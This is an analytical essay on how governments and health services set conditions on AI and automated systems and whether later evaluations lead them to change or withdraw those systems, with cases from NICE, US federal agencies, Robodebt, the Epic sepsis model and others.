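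AI software for radiotherapy was among the first to reach the end of its term. It outlines tumours and healthy organs so that doctors can aim the radiation. On 27 September 2023, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* allowed several products for three years and warned that the institute "may withdraw" the guidance if companies did not report annually. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring* uses the firmer wording "will withdraw".

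The three years ended in September 2026. NICE does not appear to have published a new decision by early December, but a review takes months, so this does not prove that the companies failed to deliver. The government, however, had already decided in favour of the technology. In March 2026 a health minister, Stephen Kinnock, told Parliament that ministers wanted cancer doctors to use AI for this task and that it "will lead to better outcomes", according to Parallel Parliament's *Radiotherapy* (2026). If NICE now found the evidence inadequate, it would contradict national policy as well as the suppliers.

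The outside assessors identified the weakness in October 2025, when no early value assessment had finished collecting evidence. NICE had set no quality standards for the data, and a company that collected poor data faced no clear penalty beyond a greater risk of rejection later. A single round of public funding had paid for seven research projects. The assessors also said that hospitals might have to pay to take a rejected product out of use.

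Heptinstall, Wakhungu and Adkins found in *Adoption and Evidence Generation in NICE Early Value Assessments (EVA) for Medtech* that products were withdrawn from the scheme in 18% of cases between 2023 and May 2025. NICE's notes give commercial reasons, not enforcement, for two removals. It removed the chest X-ray tool Red dot because the product was no longer available in the UK, and a remote-care product in September 2025 because its company had stopped trading.

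### A rollout after a disappointing trial

A condition can fail even when nobody breaks it, as happened with chest X-ray software. In 2023, NICE decided that 13 AI tools for spotting suspected lung cancer needed more research, and that hospitals should pay for them only with company funding, research grants or money from outside core NHS budgets. The government had already announced a separate £21m fund for AI in diagnosis, which paid for tools in 66 trusts and was allowed under NICE's terms.

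In March 2026 researchers published LungIMPACT, a randomised trial covering 93,326 X-rays at five trusts. In the AI group, the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. According to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, the median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with AI and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients still had to wait for a scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, advised hospitals not to use AI to reorder the queue for X-rays that family doctors request.

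Three months later the government promised the technology to every NHS trust in England. Pulse's *Chest X-ray AI tool to be rolled out across NHS* reports that the rollout is costed at £20m and due to finish by 2029, and that half of trusts already had the tool. Officials said the average time to analyse an X-ray had fallen to four days, from eight for the most complex cases. This comparison leaves out the rest of the patient's wait, which is what the trial had measured.

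The rollout may still be right, because the trial tested only the reordering of the queue, and the software might also help radiologists notice cancers. In 53 cases the AI flagged an X-ray that the radiologist's report did not, and those patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis. Another trial could usefully test whether AI can shorten that wait, but researchers will find it harder to recruit comparison hospitals now that half of trusts use the software.

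### The April 2026 deadline for US agencies

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, alongside its buying rules in M-25-22. M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test these systems, assess and monitor their effects, train staff, and give people a way to appeal. They had 365 days to document this and must disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Otherwise they had to "safely discontinue" the system, a phrase *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* quotes from the memorandum.

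This rule applied to systems already in service across the whole government, whereas a trial deadline applies to one drug. There is no official count of how many complied. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026.

| Agency | What it did with its high-impact AI |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 systems; retired four others or moved them back to development |
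| Labor | Listed one system and called it compliant; said it had paused or stopped any that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one system had safeguards, though its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two systems |
| Energy | Reclassified both deployed systems as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system; another had not met every requirement |
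| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update |

The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs, which has far more high-impact systems than the other agencies in the table, completed its paperwork and withdrew four systems. It is harder to tell whether the safeguards work, because a completed field shows only that someone entered an answer.

Reclassifying a system was easier than stopping it. The Energy Department's two systems were general Microsoft assistants at one laboratory, so the new label may well be correct. But the agency that uses a system also decides whether the strict rules apply to it, and it has more to lose by applying them once its staff rely on the system. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM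 memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document-search tool that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact. The memorandum allows a waiver if compliance would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. An agency can make that case more easily as it comes to depend more on a system.

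Under a Homeland Security directive in force since September 2026, the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including the ban on certain kinds of surveillance. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objected that such a waiver needs no independent review and has no expiry date. On paper, a waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy.

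Public records offer only a partial check. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), Congress's auditors found in February that Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information, but the entries reveal little about how its immigration-enforcement tools perform. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that the department has failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards.

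Agencies also need people to carry out the conditions. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported that an IT official at the Agriculture Department in October 2026 called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts. An agency that cuts staff, whether because it has AI or for another reason, may lose the reviewers it needs to keep its permission to use AI.

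### Loosening in Utah and stopping in Amsterdam

Utah has tried setting conditions that change as a system treats more patients. In October 2026 the state began letting an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample. In an earlier Utah pilot, another company's AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions.

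Staged review gives the company a reason to collect a record, since it gains freedom from review as cases accumulate. But a count of patients is a weak test for rare harm. If one patient in 500 received a seriously harmful prescription, there would be an 82% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients and a 37% chance of seeing none among the first 500. Even 500 faultless cases would show only that the true rate was probably below 0.6%. The short list of creams and gels that the AI may choose from probably protects patients more than the staged review does. For stronger drugs, the state would need more patients in each stage and a rule restoring full review if errors rise.

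Amsterdam spent roughly half a million euros on a model called Smart Check, then dropped it after a pilot, before anyone depended on it. The city built the model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation for possible fraud or error. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on the project in 2025. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. In the three-month pilot on live applications in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers.

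Amsterdam officials had decided what they would measure before the Smart Check pilot started. Caseworkers were still assessing applications themselves, so the city didn't have to rehire anyone when it dropped the model. If the city had first installed Smart Check everywhere and moved its caseworkers to other jobs, the same results could have led to another round of adjustments instead.

### Existing systems under the EU AI Act

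The EU's AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A high-risk system already on the market when those duties begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If public authorities use the system, its suppliers and users must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The Act's bans apply to every system, whatever its age.

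An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. The duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, a delay of 16 months, and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, a delay of a year. The cut-off for counting as an existing system moves with the start date, so suppliers also have more time for their systems to qualify.

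An employer could install a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep using it for years without its supplier having to meet the high-risk duties. A competing tool released in January 2028 would have to meet them from the start. The older tool has a cost advantage, and its supplier has a reason to avoid improvements large enough to count as a significant change. Frequent model updates should bring many old systems under the Act, but only if regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

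Legislators often exempt existing products because users bought them in good faith and removing them suddenly would be disruptive. With AI, the exemption covers the systems people depend on most. M-25-21 avoided this by setting one deadline for old and new systems, though agencies decided which systems the deadline covered.

### When a supplier can ignore the threat

A supplier deciding whether to run a required study has to weigh the threat of losing approval against the risk that the study will show its product doesn't work. Suppose an AI tool used in 100 hospitals will earn its supplier £12m in profit over the coming years if the hospitals keep using it. The health service has made its approval conditional on a study that would cost the supplier £3m. There is a 40% chance that the study will show the tool doesn't help, in which case the hospitals will drop it.

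If the supplier runs the study, it can expect 0.6 × 12 − 3, or £4.2m. If it does nothing, it keeps the £12m unless the health service withdraws the tool. If the chance of withdrawal is *q*, the supplier can expect 12 × (1 − *q*) by doing nothing, which is more than £4.2m whenever *q* is below 65%. So even a 50% chance of withdrawal would not persuade the supplier to run the study.

A supplier that is 90% sure of its product can expect £7.8m from the study, so a 35% chance of withdrawal is enough of a threat to make the study worthwhile. The suppliers with the most reason to doubt their products need the strongest threat. The consequences of missing evidence must also be nearly as severe as those of bad evidence. If officials act firmly on failed trials but are patient with late ones, a company worried about its results will delay them.

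As the tool spreads, officials become less likely to withdraw it, and buyers have less leverage over the contract. A supplier serving 100 hospitals has more profit at stake than one serving ten, but less reason to believe that officials would take the tool away.

### Expiry dates, price cuts and caps

One proposed remedy is for permissions to expire automatically, so that officials must decide whether to renew them, as they would at a contract's extension point. This would have helped at NICE, which plans to review its chest X-ray guidance only when new evidence is likely to change it, so a lack of evidence doesn't trigger a review. But officials can renew out of habit, and the Cancer Drugs Fund was itself supposed to be temporary. In the example, expiry would work only if the supplier believed there was about a two-in-three chance that officials would let the permission lapse. Officials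 will do that only if hospitals have an alternative to the system.

A price cut is easier to carry out than withdrawal because hospitals keep the tool. If late evidence triggered an automatic cut that removed more than 65% of the supplier's profit, the supplier would do better to run the study. The reformed Cancer Drugs Fund shows that a health service can write this kind of rule into a scheme, although the fund's rebates respond to overspending, not missing data. A price cut has no effect on AI that an agency gets for $1. Price cuts also leave patients exposed to an unproven tool, which the supplier may neglect if it earns too little.

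Capping the number of hospitals changes the supplier's incentives most. If only ten hospitals can use the tool until the study is complete, the supplier earns at most £1.2m without the study, compared with an expected £4.2m with it. The supplier would pay for the study even if it were certain that nobody would ever withdraw the tool, because it wants to sell to the other 90 hospitals.

A cap has the same drawbacks as a small pilot, and whoever sets it must also control every budget that could pay for the tool. For example, half of trusts acquired chest X-ray software through other funds while NICE was still asking for research.

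An overseer can still refuse to add new sites for a system already in wide use. In the example, each hospital is worth £0.12m to the supplier, so this freeze is enough by itself if fewer than 35 hospitals have the tool. If 50 have it, the supplier would earn £6m by doing nothing, and the overseer would need to combine the freeze with a price cut that removes more than 30% of that profit. If all 100 have it, a freeze has no effect because there are no sites left to add.

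## Whether evaluation after adoption changes what happens

Even when a supplier runs the study it promised, somebody has to act on the result. A retrospective evaluation, meaning a study, audit or inquiry into a system already in use, usually goes to people who rely on that system or have defended it in public. Researchers have counted how often officials and doctors follow evidence, but mostly on things that are inexpensive to change, such as the wording of a letter. For large public systems and AI, the evidence on this consists of individual cases.

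### What American cities did with their own trials

Between 2015 and 2019 the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services, helped 30 US cities run 73 randomised trials. Each trial tested a small change to a letter or email, such as a simpler notice asking drivers to pay overdue traffic fines. Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos asked every department involved whether it had used any of the tested versions since its trial (*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, 2024).

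The conditions favoured adoption because the changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the evidence came from each city's own residents. On average, the new versions raised the response rate by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Even so, the cities kept using a tested version after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%).

In a shorter policy brief, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) compare what happened with the predictions of 118 researchers and practitioners.

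| Kind of trial | Number of trials | Share the experts expected cities to adopt | Share the cities adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect or a negative one | 16 | 11% | 25% |
| Positive effect that could be chance | 24 | 23% | 25% |
| Clear positive effect | 33 | 47% | 30% |
| Letter or email invented for the trial | 52 | 30% | 12% |
| Change to a letter or email the city already sent | 21 | 41% | 67% |

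The experts expected results to have a large effect on adoption, but the effect seems to have been small. Cities adopted 30% of the clear successes and 25% of everything else. Because the sample is small, a standard calculation gives a wide range for the true gap, from 15 points in favor of everything else to 26 points in favor of the clear successes. That range narrowly excludes the 29-point gap implied by the experts' predictions, but it does not exclude a moderate effect of good evidence.

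The gap between old and new letters is much too large to be chance. It remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, and it was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. They attribute it to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a notice has staff and a routine for sending it, so adopting the better version means changing some words. A city that created a letter for the trial has to decide to keep sending it, and most of those cities sent nothing afterwards. When asked what would have helped them adopt a successful change, city employees ranked priority from senior decision-makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

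Because of inertia, the outcomes the cities cared about improved by an average of only 0.89 percentage points. They would have improved by 2.70 points if the cities had adopted every effective change.

Unlike a trial letter, which disappears unless somebody decides to continue it, an AI system already in service keeps running unless somebody decides to stop it. An unfavourable evaluation therefore has to overcome the same inertia that kept the cities' old letters in use. The city study did not examine withdrawals, so this is an inference from its explanation. The explanation also suggests that some recommendations will be easier to carry out than others. If evaluators find that an AI tool for sorting referrals overlooks elderly patients, a hospital can lower the tool's alert threshold in an afternoon, but a weekly check of the cases it missed would need staff, a budget and a place on someone's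 schedule.

### Showing mayors the research

Officials may also fail to use evidence because nobody has shown it to them. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested this with the leaders of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

In the first of two experiments, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own town. They could then give up some tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn what a real trial had found. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They gave up more for large studies than for small ones, and those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, although about a quarter of officials did not change theirs.

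The second experiment tested whether mayors would act on evidence. At a convention in 2016, the researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on trials of reminder letters to taxpayers. These letters are cheap and had raised tax payments elsewhere. About 38% of the invited mayors attended. A survey of local officials 15 to 24 months later found that attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points. Of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% sent them.

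Ten points is a large effect for a 45-minute session. But if the mayors who attended were otherwise like the rest, about 58 in every 100 attendees had not adopted a cheap policy a year or two after hearing good evidence for it. Because fewer than two in five invited mayors came, the invitation raised the use of letters by only about four points.

Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may have worked by reminding mayors about unpaid tax, or by telling them that reminder letters existed. They found no increase in financial incentives for paying, another common tax policy, which counts against a general reminder effect. The experiment does not show how mayors would have responded to evidence against something they were already doing. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the evidence had more influence on municipalities that already sent some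 kind of letter, which fits their account of inertia.

### Doctors and tight blood-sugar control

Medicine has the best evidence on withdrawal, because trials often test treatments that doctors already use. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* cites a review of original articles published in a leading medical journal from 2001 to 2010. Of these articles, 27% retested an established practice, and 40% of those found that the practice did not work or did harm. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) reports 396 such reversals. Researchers have more reason to retest practices they doubt, so the 40% figure does not apply to medicine as a whole.

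The clearest case is blood sugar control in intensive care. In 2001 a trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that using insulin to keep patients' blood sugar within a narrow normal range reduced deaths, and American hospitals adopted the practice, known as tight glycaemic control. In 2009 NICE-SUGAR, a much larger international trial with about 6,100 patients, found that the practice increased deaths. After 90 days, 27.5% of patients under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% of the others, or about one extra death for every 38 patients treated this way.

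Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, followed 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients had tightly controlled blood sugar on their first day. After the trial, that share rose by a relative 1.7% or so every quarter, and it did not fall after NICE-SUGAR. The only change after NICE-SUGAR was an immediate 22% drop in the proportion of patients whose blood sugar went dangerously low.

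That drop may mean that doctors learned to avoid the most visible harm of the practice without giving it up. The measure is imperfect because the study recorded each patient's most extreme reading on the first day, and some patients fall within the narrow range without insulin. It is better for showing a trend over time than for counting the doctors who were following the old advice.

Hospitals elsewhere responded differently. *Trends in practice of blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2015) found that blood-sugar levels rose in seven Dutch intensive care units between 2008 and 2014. Some of the shifts followed NICE-SUGAR and a revised international guideline, but shifts were more common after a unit rewrote its own guideline. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* reports that units there had never adopted tight control, despite the recommendations of the time, so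 NICE-SUGAR required only minor changes.

In medicine, a local guideline is like the letter a city already sends. Once a unit changes it, nurses follow the new target on the next shift without having to read the trial. Publishing evidence is a weaker method. Heus, van Dulmen and colleagues (2023) note in *What are Effective Strategies to Reduce Low-Value Care?*, a review of 121 randomised studies, that lists of treatments to question have not been enough to reduce the use of those treatments. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, a review of 140 trials, found moderately good evidence for combining training with audit and feedback, in which doctors see figures on their own prescribing. More than half of those trials concerned antibiotics, and the median follow-up was only 287 days, so it is less clear how long the change lasts.

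ACP's *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015) reports that a commentary published with the American study advised hospitals to phase in new practices gradually and to wait, where they could, for several good trials. The Australian and New Zealand units had in effect done so.

AI software is easier to withdraw than a doctor's habit because a hospital can remove an alert from every screen at once. But if doctors have learned to wait for the alert before looking for the condition, removing the alert will not restore their old habit of looking.

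### The Summary Care Record

The Summary Care Record, which continued after the NHS's National Programme for IT ended, lists a patient's medicines, allergies and bad reactions so that doctors can check them in an emergency. The Department of Health paid about £1m for an independent evaluation from 2007 to 2010, but did not wait for the results before starting a national rollout in mid-2008. By May 2010 the NHS had written to 29.8 million people telling them they would have a record unless they opted out.

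Greenhalgh, Stramer and colleagues (2010), in *Adoption and non-adoption of a shared electronic summary record in England*, analysed 416,325 consultations at out-of-hours and walk-in centres in three districts. They also interviewed more than 140 people and watched 214 consultations. Staff opened a record in 4% of all consultations, and in 21% of those where the patient had one. Whether they opened an available record depended more on the clinician than on any other factor measured. Some clinicians never did, while one did so 84% of the time.

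Policymakers had expected safer care, shorter consultations and fewer hospital referrals. The researchers found no reduction in consultation length or referrals. They also found no direct evidence of safer care, though their observations were consistent with the record occasionally preventing a serious medication error. Records helped in some consultations, particularly with patients who could not speak for themselves. The records were sometimes wrong or incomplete, and clinicians generally treated them with suitable caution.

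The government that received these findings had a political reason to use them. Quinn reported in the doctors' magazine *Pulse* that both parties in the new coalition had promised before the May 2010 election to abandon the national system. But on 3 June, about two weeks before the evaluation came out, the health minister Simon Burns told Parliament that the NHS would keep creating records, according to Digital Health News' *NHS IT minister says SCR 'will continue'* (2010).

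Burns then set up two reviews, one on what the record should contain and one on what patients should be told. Neither review's remit included whether the benefits justified the system. In October he accepted their advice to limit the record to basic information and to include an opt-out form in future letters, but not to write again to the almost 30 million patients already contacted (Digital Health News, *Summary Care Record given go-ahead*, 2010). The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, welcomed the changes, although in June it had said that the NHS should not have begun the rollout before the evaluation appeared (Digital Health News, *SCR evaluation finds few benefits*, 2010). By October the NHS had created 3 million records, twice as many as in the spring, according to the Department of Health.

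Ministers may have been right to keep the Summary Care Record. The evaluators had measured a system that most patients did not yet have, and a clinician who seldom finds a record will soon stop looking. Use later grew, and staff opened 46,909 records in one week of July 2015, according to Digital Health News' *SCR ‘at tipping point’ with clinicians* (2015). The service is still running. Heavier use shows that clinicians came to find the record convenient, but it does not show that patients became safer. The evaluation probably affected the record's design most, since the reviews addressed consent problems that the researchers had also described.

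The same department treated a related product, HealthSpace, differently. Patients could use this website to store health information and, with an advanced account, see their Summary Care Record. Greenhalgh's team found that only 2,913 people, or 0.13% of those invited, had opened an advanced account, against a forecast of 5% to 10%. According to Digital Health News' *NHS PHR HealthSpace fails to deliver* (2010), the department dismissed the study as "a historical snapshot" and said it would keep developing the site.

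Eighteen months later the department's clinical director for informatics, Charles Gutteridge, announced that HealthSpace would close. "It is too difficult to log on," he said in a speech (*Final death knell for HealthSpace*, Digital Health News, 2012). The researchers had reported a similar problem, but their study may not have been decisive, because officials had already rejected a £98m expansion as too risky in 2009. HealthSpace had so few users that hardly anyone objected to the closure. The Summary Care Record, by contrast, had millions of patients enrolled, contracts with suppliers, and support from emergency doctors and patients' groups.

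### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for three years despite repeated warnings that it was inaccurate and unlawful. It used a simple automated calculation, not machine learning, but it raises the same question of who can stop a system that makes decisions on a large scale.

The scheme looked for people who had received too much in welfare payments. It took a person's income for the year from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and truthfully declared no income while she claimed benefits for the next six months. Averaging would show her earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000. People in her position had to prove otherwise, sometimes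 with payslips several years old.

Before Robodebt, officials rarely used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence. Robodebt made it the sole basis for a debt. LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers, describes most of the warnings that followed, drawing on the report of the royal commission into the scheme.

| When | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
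| November 2014 | Lawyers tell the Department of Social Services that averaging does not comply with the law | No evidence that it told the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme |
| Early 2015 | Papers for two ministers mention that the law may have to change | The proposal that went to Cabinet omits the point |
| Before the 2016 launch | Pilot tests find errors in 95% of cases, mostly overstating the debt | The department launches the scheme |
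| Late 2016 | Journalists report families in distress and a young man's suicide | Letters continue at more than 20,000 a week |
| January 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opens an inquiry | Officials mislead it, and its report does not deal with legality |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging is unlawful | The departments do not pass the ruling to anyone who could change the policy |

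The pilot result comes from AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*. It is the most striking entry because the department had run the kind of small test meant to prevent a bad rollout, and the test worked but did not stop the launch.

The Ombudsman's inquiry made matters worse in one respect, because its report did not address the law and defenders of Robodebt could cite it as independent scrutiny that the scheme had survived. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary written for APRA, Australia's financial regulator, quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who listed four oversight bodies that had failed in "presenting any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance". The tribunal could overturn one person's debt, but its ruling did not bind the department in other cases, and the Ombudsman could only recommend changes.

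The scheme finally reached a court that could bind the government when Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, represented Madeleine Masterton and then Deanna Amato in the Federal Court. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, cancelled each woman's debt while her case was under way. Riley's *Centrelink folds in Robodebt case* reports that the agency told Amato her A$2,754 debt was really A$1.48. Cancelling a disputed debt can leave a court with nothing to decide, and an agency with thousands of similar debts can afford to do it whenever someone sues.

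Amato's case continued. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone on 19 November 2019 and confirmed that it had received legal advice on the court challenges. Six days later it conceded to the court that Amato's debt was unlawful, and on 27 November the judge made orders to that effect with both sides' agreement. The concession came five years after the first legal advice and two years and eight months after the tribunal's ruling.

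Robodebt was meant to save A$4.7bn. It saved A$406m and cost A$971m, according to AAP, so the government lost about A$565m, not counting the harm to the people it pursued. The 2020 settlement of about A$1.2bn consisted of more than A$720m in refunds, about A$112m in compensation, and debts the government gave up collecting.

The government could still recover genuine overpayments without the averaging calculation, by asking for payslips or bank records. But it depended on the promised saving, which was already in the budget. Stopping the scheme meant finding the money elsewhere and admitting that hundreds of thousands of people had paid debts they might not have owed, so continuing for another month was always easier to defend than ending it.

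The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several would direct warnings to someone who must respond. Proposals to Cabinet would have to state whether the law needed changing and include any legal advice on this. Officials would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and the tribunal's successor would publish important rulings on welfare. The commission also asked the government to consider creating a body that could audit automated decisions. These measures would have made the 2014 advice and the 2017 ruling much harder to conceal. They would not by themselves have forced anyone to stop the scheme, since even the proposed audit body would only monitor.

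Individuals faced scrutiny even later. The commission put its referrals for investigation in a sealed chapter, which became public nearly two and a half years afterwards, after the investigations had ended, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

### Why public bodies drop algorithms

Robodebt is unusually well documented because a royal commission can compel witnesses and documents. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, looked for wider patterns. It traced 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, in fields such as fraud detection, child protection and policing.

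Agencies often cancelled a system because they had concluded that it did not work well enough. Press investigations, campaigns and lawsuits also played a part, frequently together. One example was SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government databases to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. A court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the law behind it violated the right to private life, and the government did not appeal. As with Robodebt, the people who brought the case could win by showing that the system broke the law, without proving that it performed badly.

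A study of accuracy usually reports a degree of error, such as a rate of 12%, and an agency can reply that staff make mistakes too or that the next version will be better. A ruling on legality leaves the agency less room to reply. But courts can act only on harms that the law recognises, and a tool that is merely useless usually breaks no law.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 cases in which an organisation gave up an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. It identifies six phases, which can repeat: discovery of a problem, diagnosis of its cause, dissemination of that information, dialogue between the organisation and its critics, the organisation's decision, and death, when it has to remove the system. An evaluation mostly contributes to diagnosis, so a technically excellent study can have no effect if nobody publicises it or the owner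 refuses to discuss it.

Robodebt's problems were diagnosed in 2014 and well publicized by early 2017. They went uncorrected because the government could win the argument about them, or end it, until a court was about to decide.

Both studies included only systems that organisations had given up, so they can't show how likely an unfavourable study or a lawsuit is to end a system's use. Suppose campaigners sue over 100 algorithms and get 10 cancelled. A list of cancelled systems would include those 10 but not the 90 still running, which would make lawsuits look much more effective than they were.

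### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known outside test of a medical AI in use was of Epic's sepsis prediction tool, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

At the alert threshold the Michigan team tested, Epic's model flagged 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. It also flagged about 6,100 stays without sepsis, so only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Epic had reported that its model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. The Michigan team found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

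Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as the company expected customers to do. In 2022, however, Epic released a revised version. According to the health news site STAT, it changed the definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

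The evaluation therefore led to changes in the product but not to its withdrawal. No regulator had approved the model, so none had an approval to revoke. Each hospital had to decide whether to switch off the alerts, and could do so while keeping the rest of Epic's records system. Most hospitals could instead use older scoring rules based on temperature, pulse and blood tests, though those rules also produce many false alarms.

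A later Michigan study shows how hard it is to settle whether such a tool helps. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *NEJM AI*, found that Epic's model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, which tests for infection in the blood. The model appeared to be relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. The records came from before the revision, so a hospital using the new version could reasonably say that the study tested a different model.

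### Copilot in the British civil service

AI office assistants are harder to evaluate because most of their effects are small and nobody is obviously harmed. From October to December 2024, Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Excel. About 700 had volunteered, and the department chose the other 300 at random.

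Its evaluation appeared in August 2025. Staff using the tool wrote emails and summarised reports faster, and did both well. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, and made presentations faster but to a lower standard. Most users were satisfied. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though it had not designed the evaluation mainly to test that and had collected little data on it.

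By then the government had published a more flattering figure. In June 2025 it reported that 20,000 civil servants in a trial across several departments had saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The figure is self-reported. It compares an estimate of how long a task took with a guess at how long it would otherwise have taken, so it has the weakness of a before-and-after comparison and also depends on memory.

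The low price makes a disappointing result easy to accept. If a licence costs £20 a month and an official's time costs £30 an hour, the tool pays for itself by saving 40 minutes a month, and nearly any enthusiastic user will report more than that. To influence the decision, an evaluator would have to show whether departments used the saved time well, for example by answering more letters from the public. That requires counting the letters answered by teams with and without licences. The 300 randomly chosen staff would have been a good starting point if the department had measured the same outputs for similar colleagues without the tool.

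### A trial in 2026 that did not stop a rollout

The chest X-ray software that the NHS is extending to every trust in England had a much stronger evaluation than Copilot did. Ministers announced the rollout although the LungIMPACT trial had found no clear reduction in the time to a cancer diagnosis.

Poor timing or a weak design cannot explain that decision. The software sped up the radiologist's report, so the government could cite a real improvement in that step even though patients were diagnosed no sooner. An overseer can make this harder by stating which measure will be decisive before the results arrive, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model.

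### The cases compared

| Case | When the evidence came | Who could stop it | Substitute | Legal force of the evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight blood-sugar control | Eight years after the trial that made it popular | Each intensive care unit | A looser target | None | Little change in the US, more in Dutch units |
| Summary Care Record | Two years into the national rollout | Ministers | Asking the patient or the family doctor | None | Kept, with less data and an easier opt-out |
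| HealthSpace | Three years after launch, with few users | The health department | Few people needed one | None | Closed |
| Robodebt | Before launch and repeatedly afterwards | Ministers, or a court | Payslips and bank records | None until the Federal Court case | Stopped after three years |
| Epic sepsis model | After hundreds of hospitals had installed it | Each hospital | Older scoring rules | None | Supplier revised the model |
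| Copilot at the business department | Eight months after a three-month pilot | The department | Staff working unaided | None | Mixed results published |
| Chest X-ray AI | When about half of trusts had it | Ministers and trusts | Radiologists reading X-rays in the usual order | None | Extended to every trust |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | During a pilot | The city | Caseworkers still doing the job | None | Dropped |

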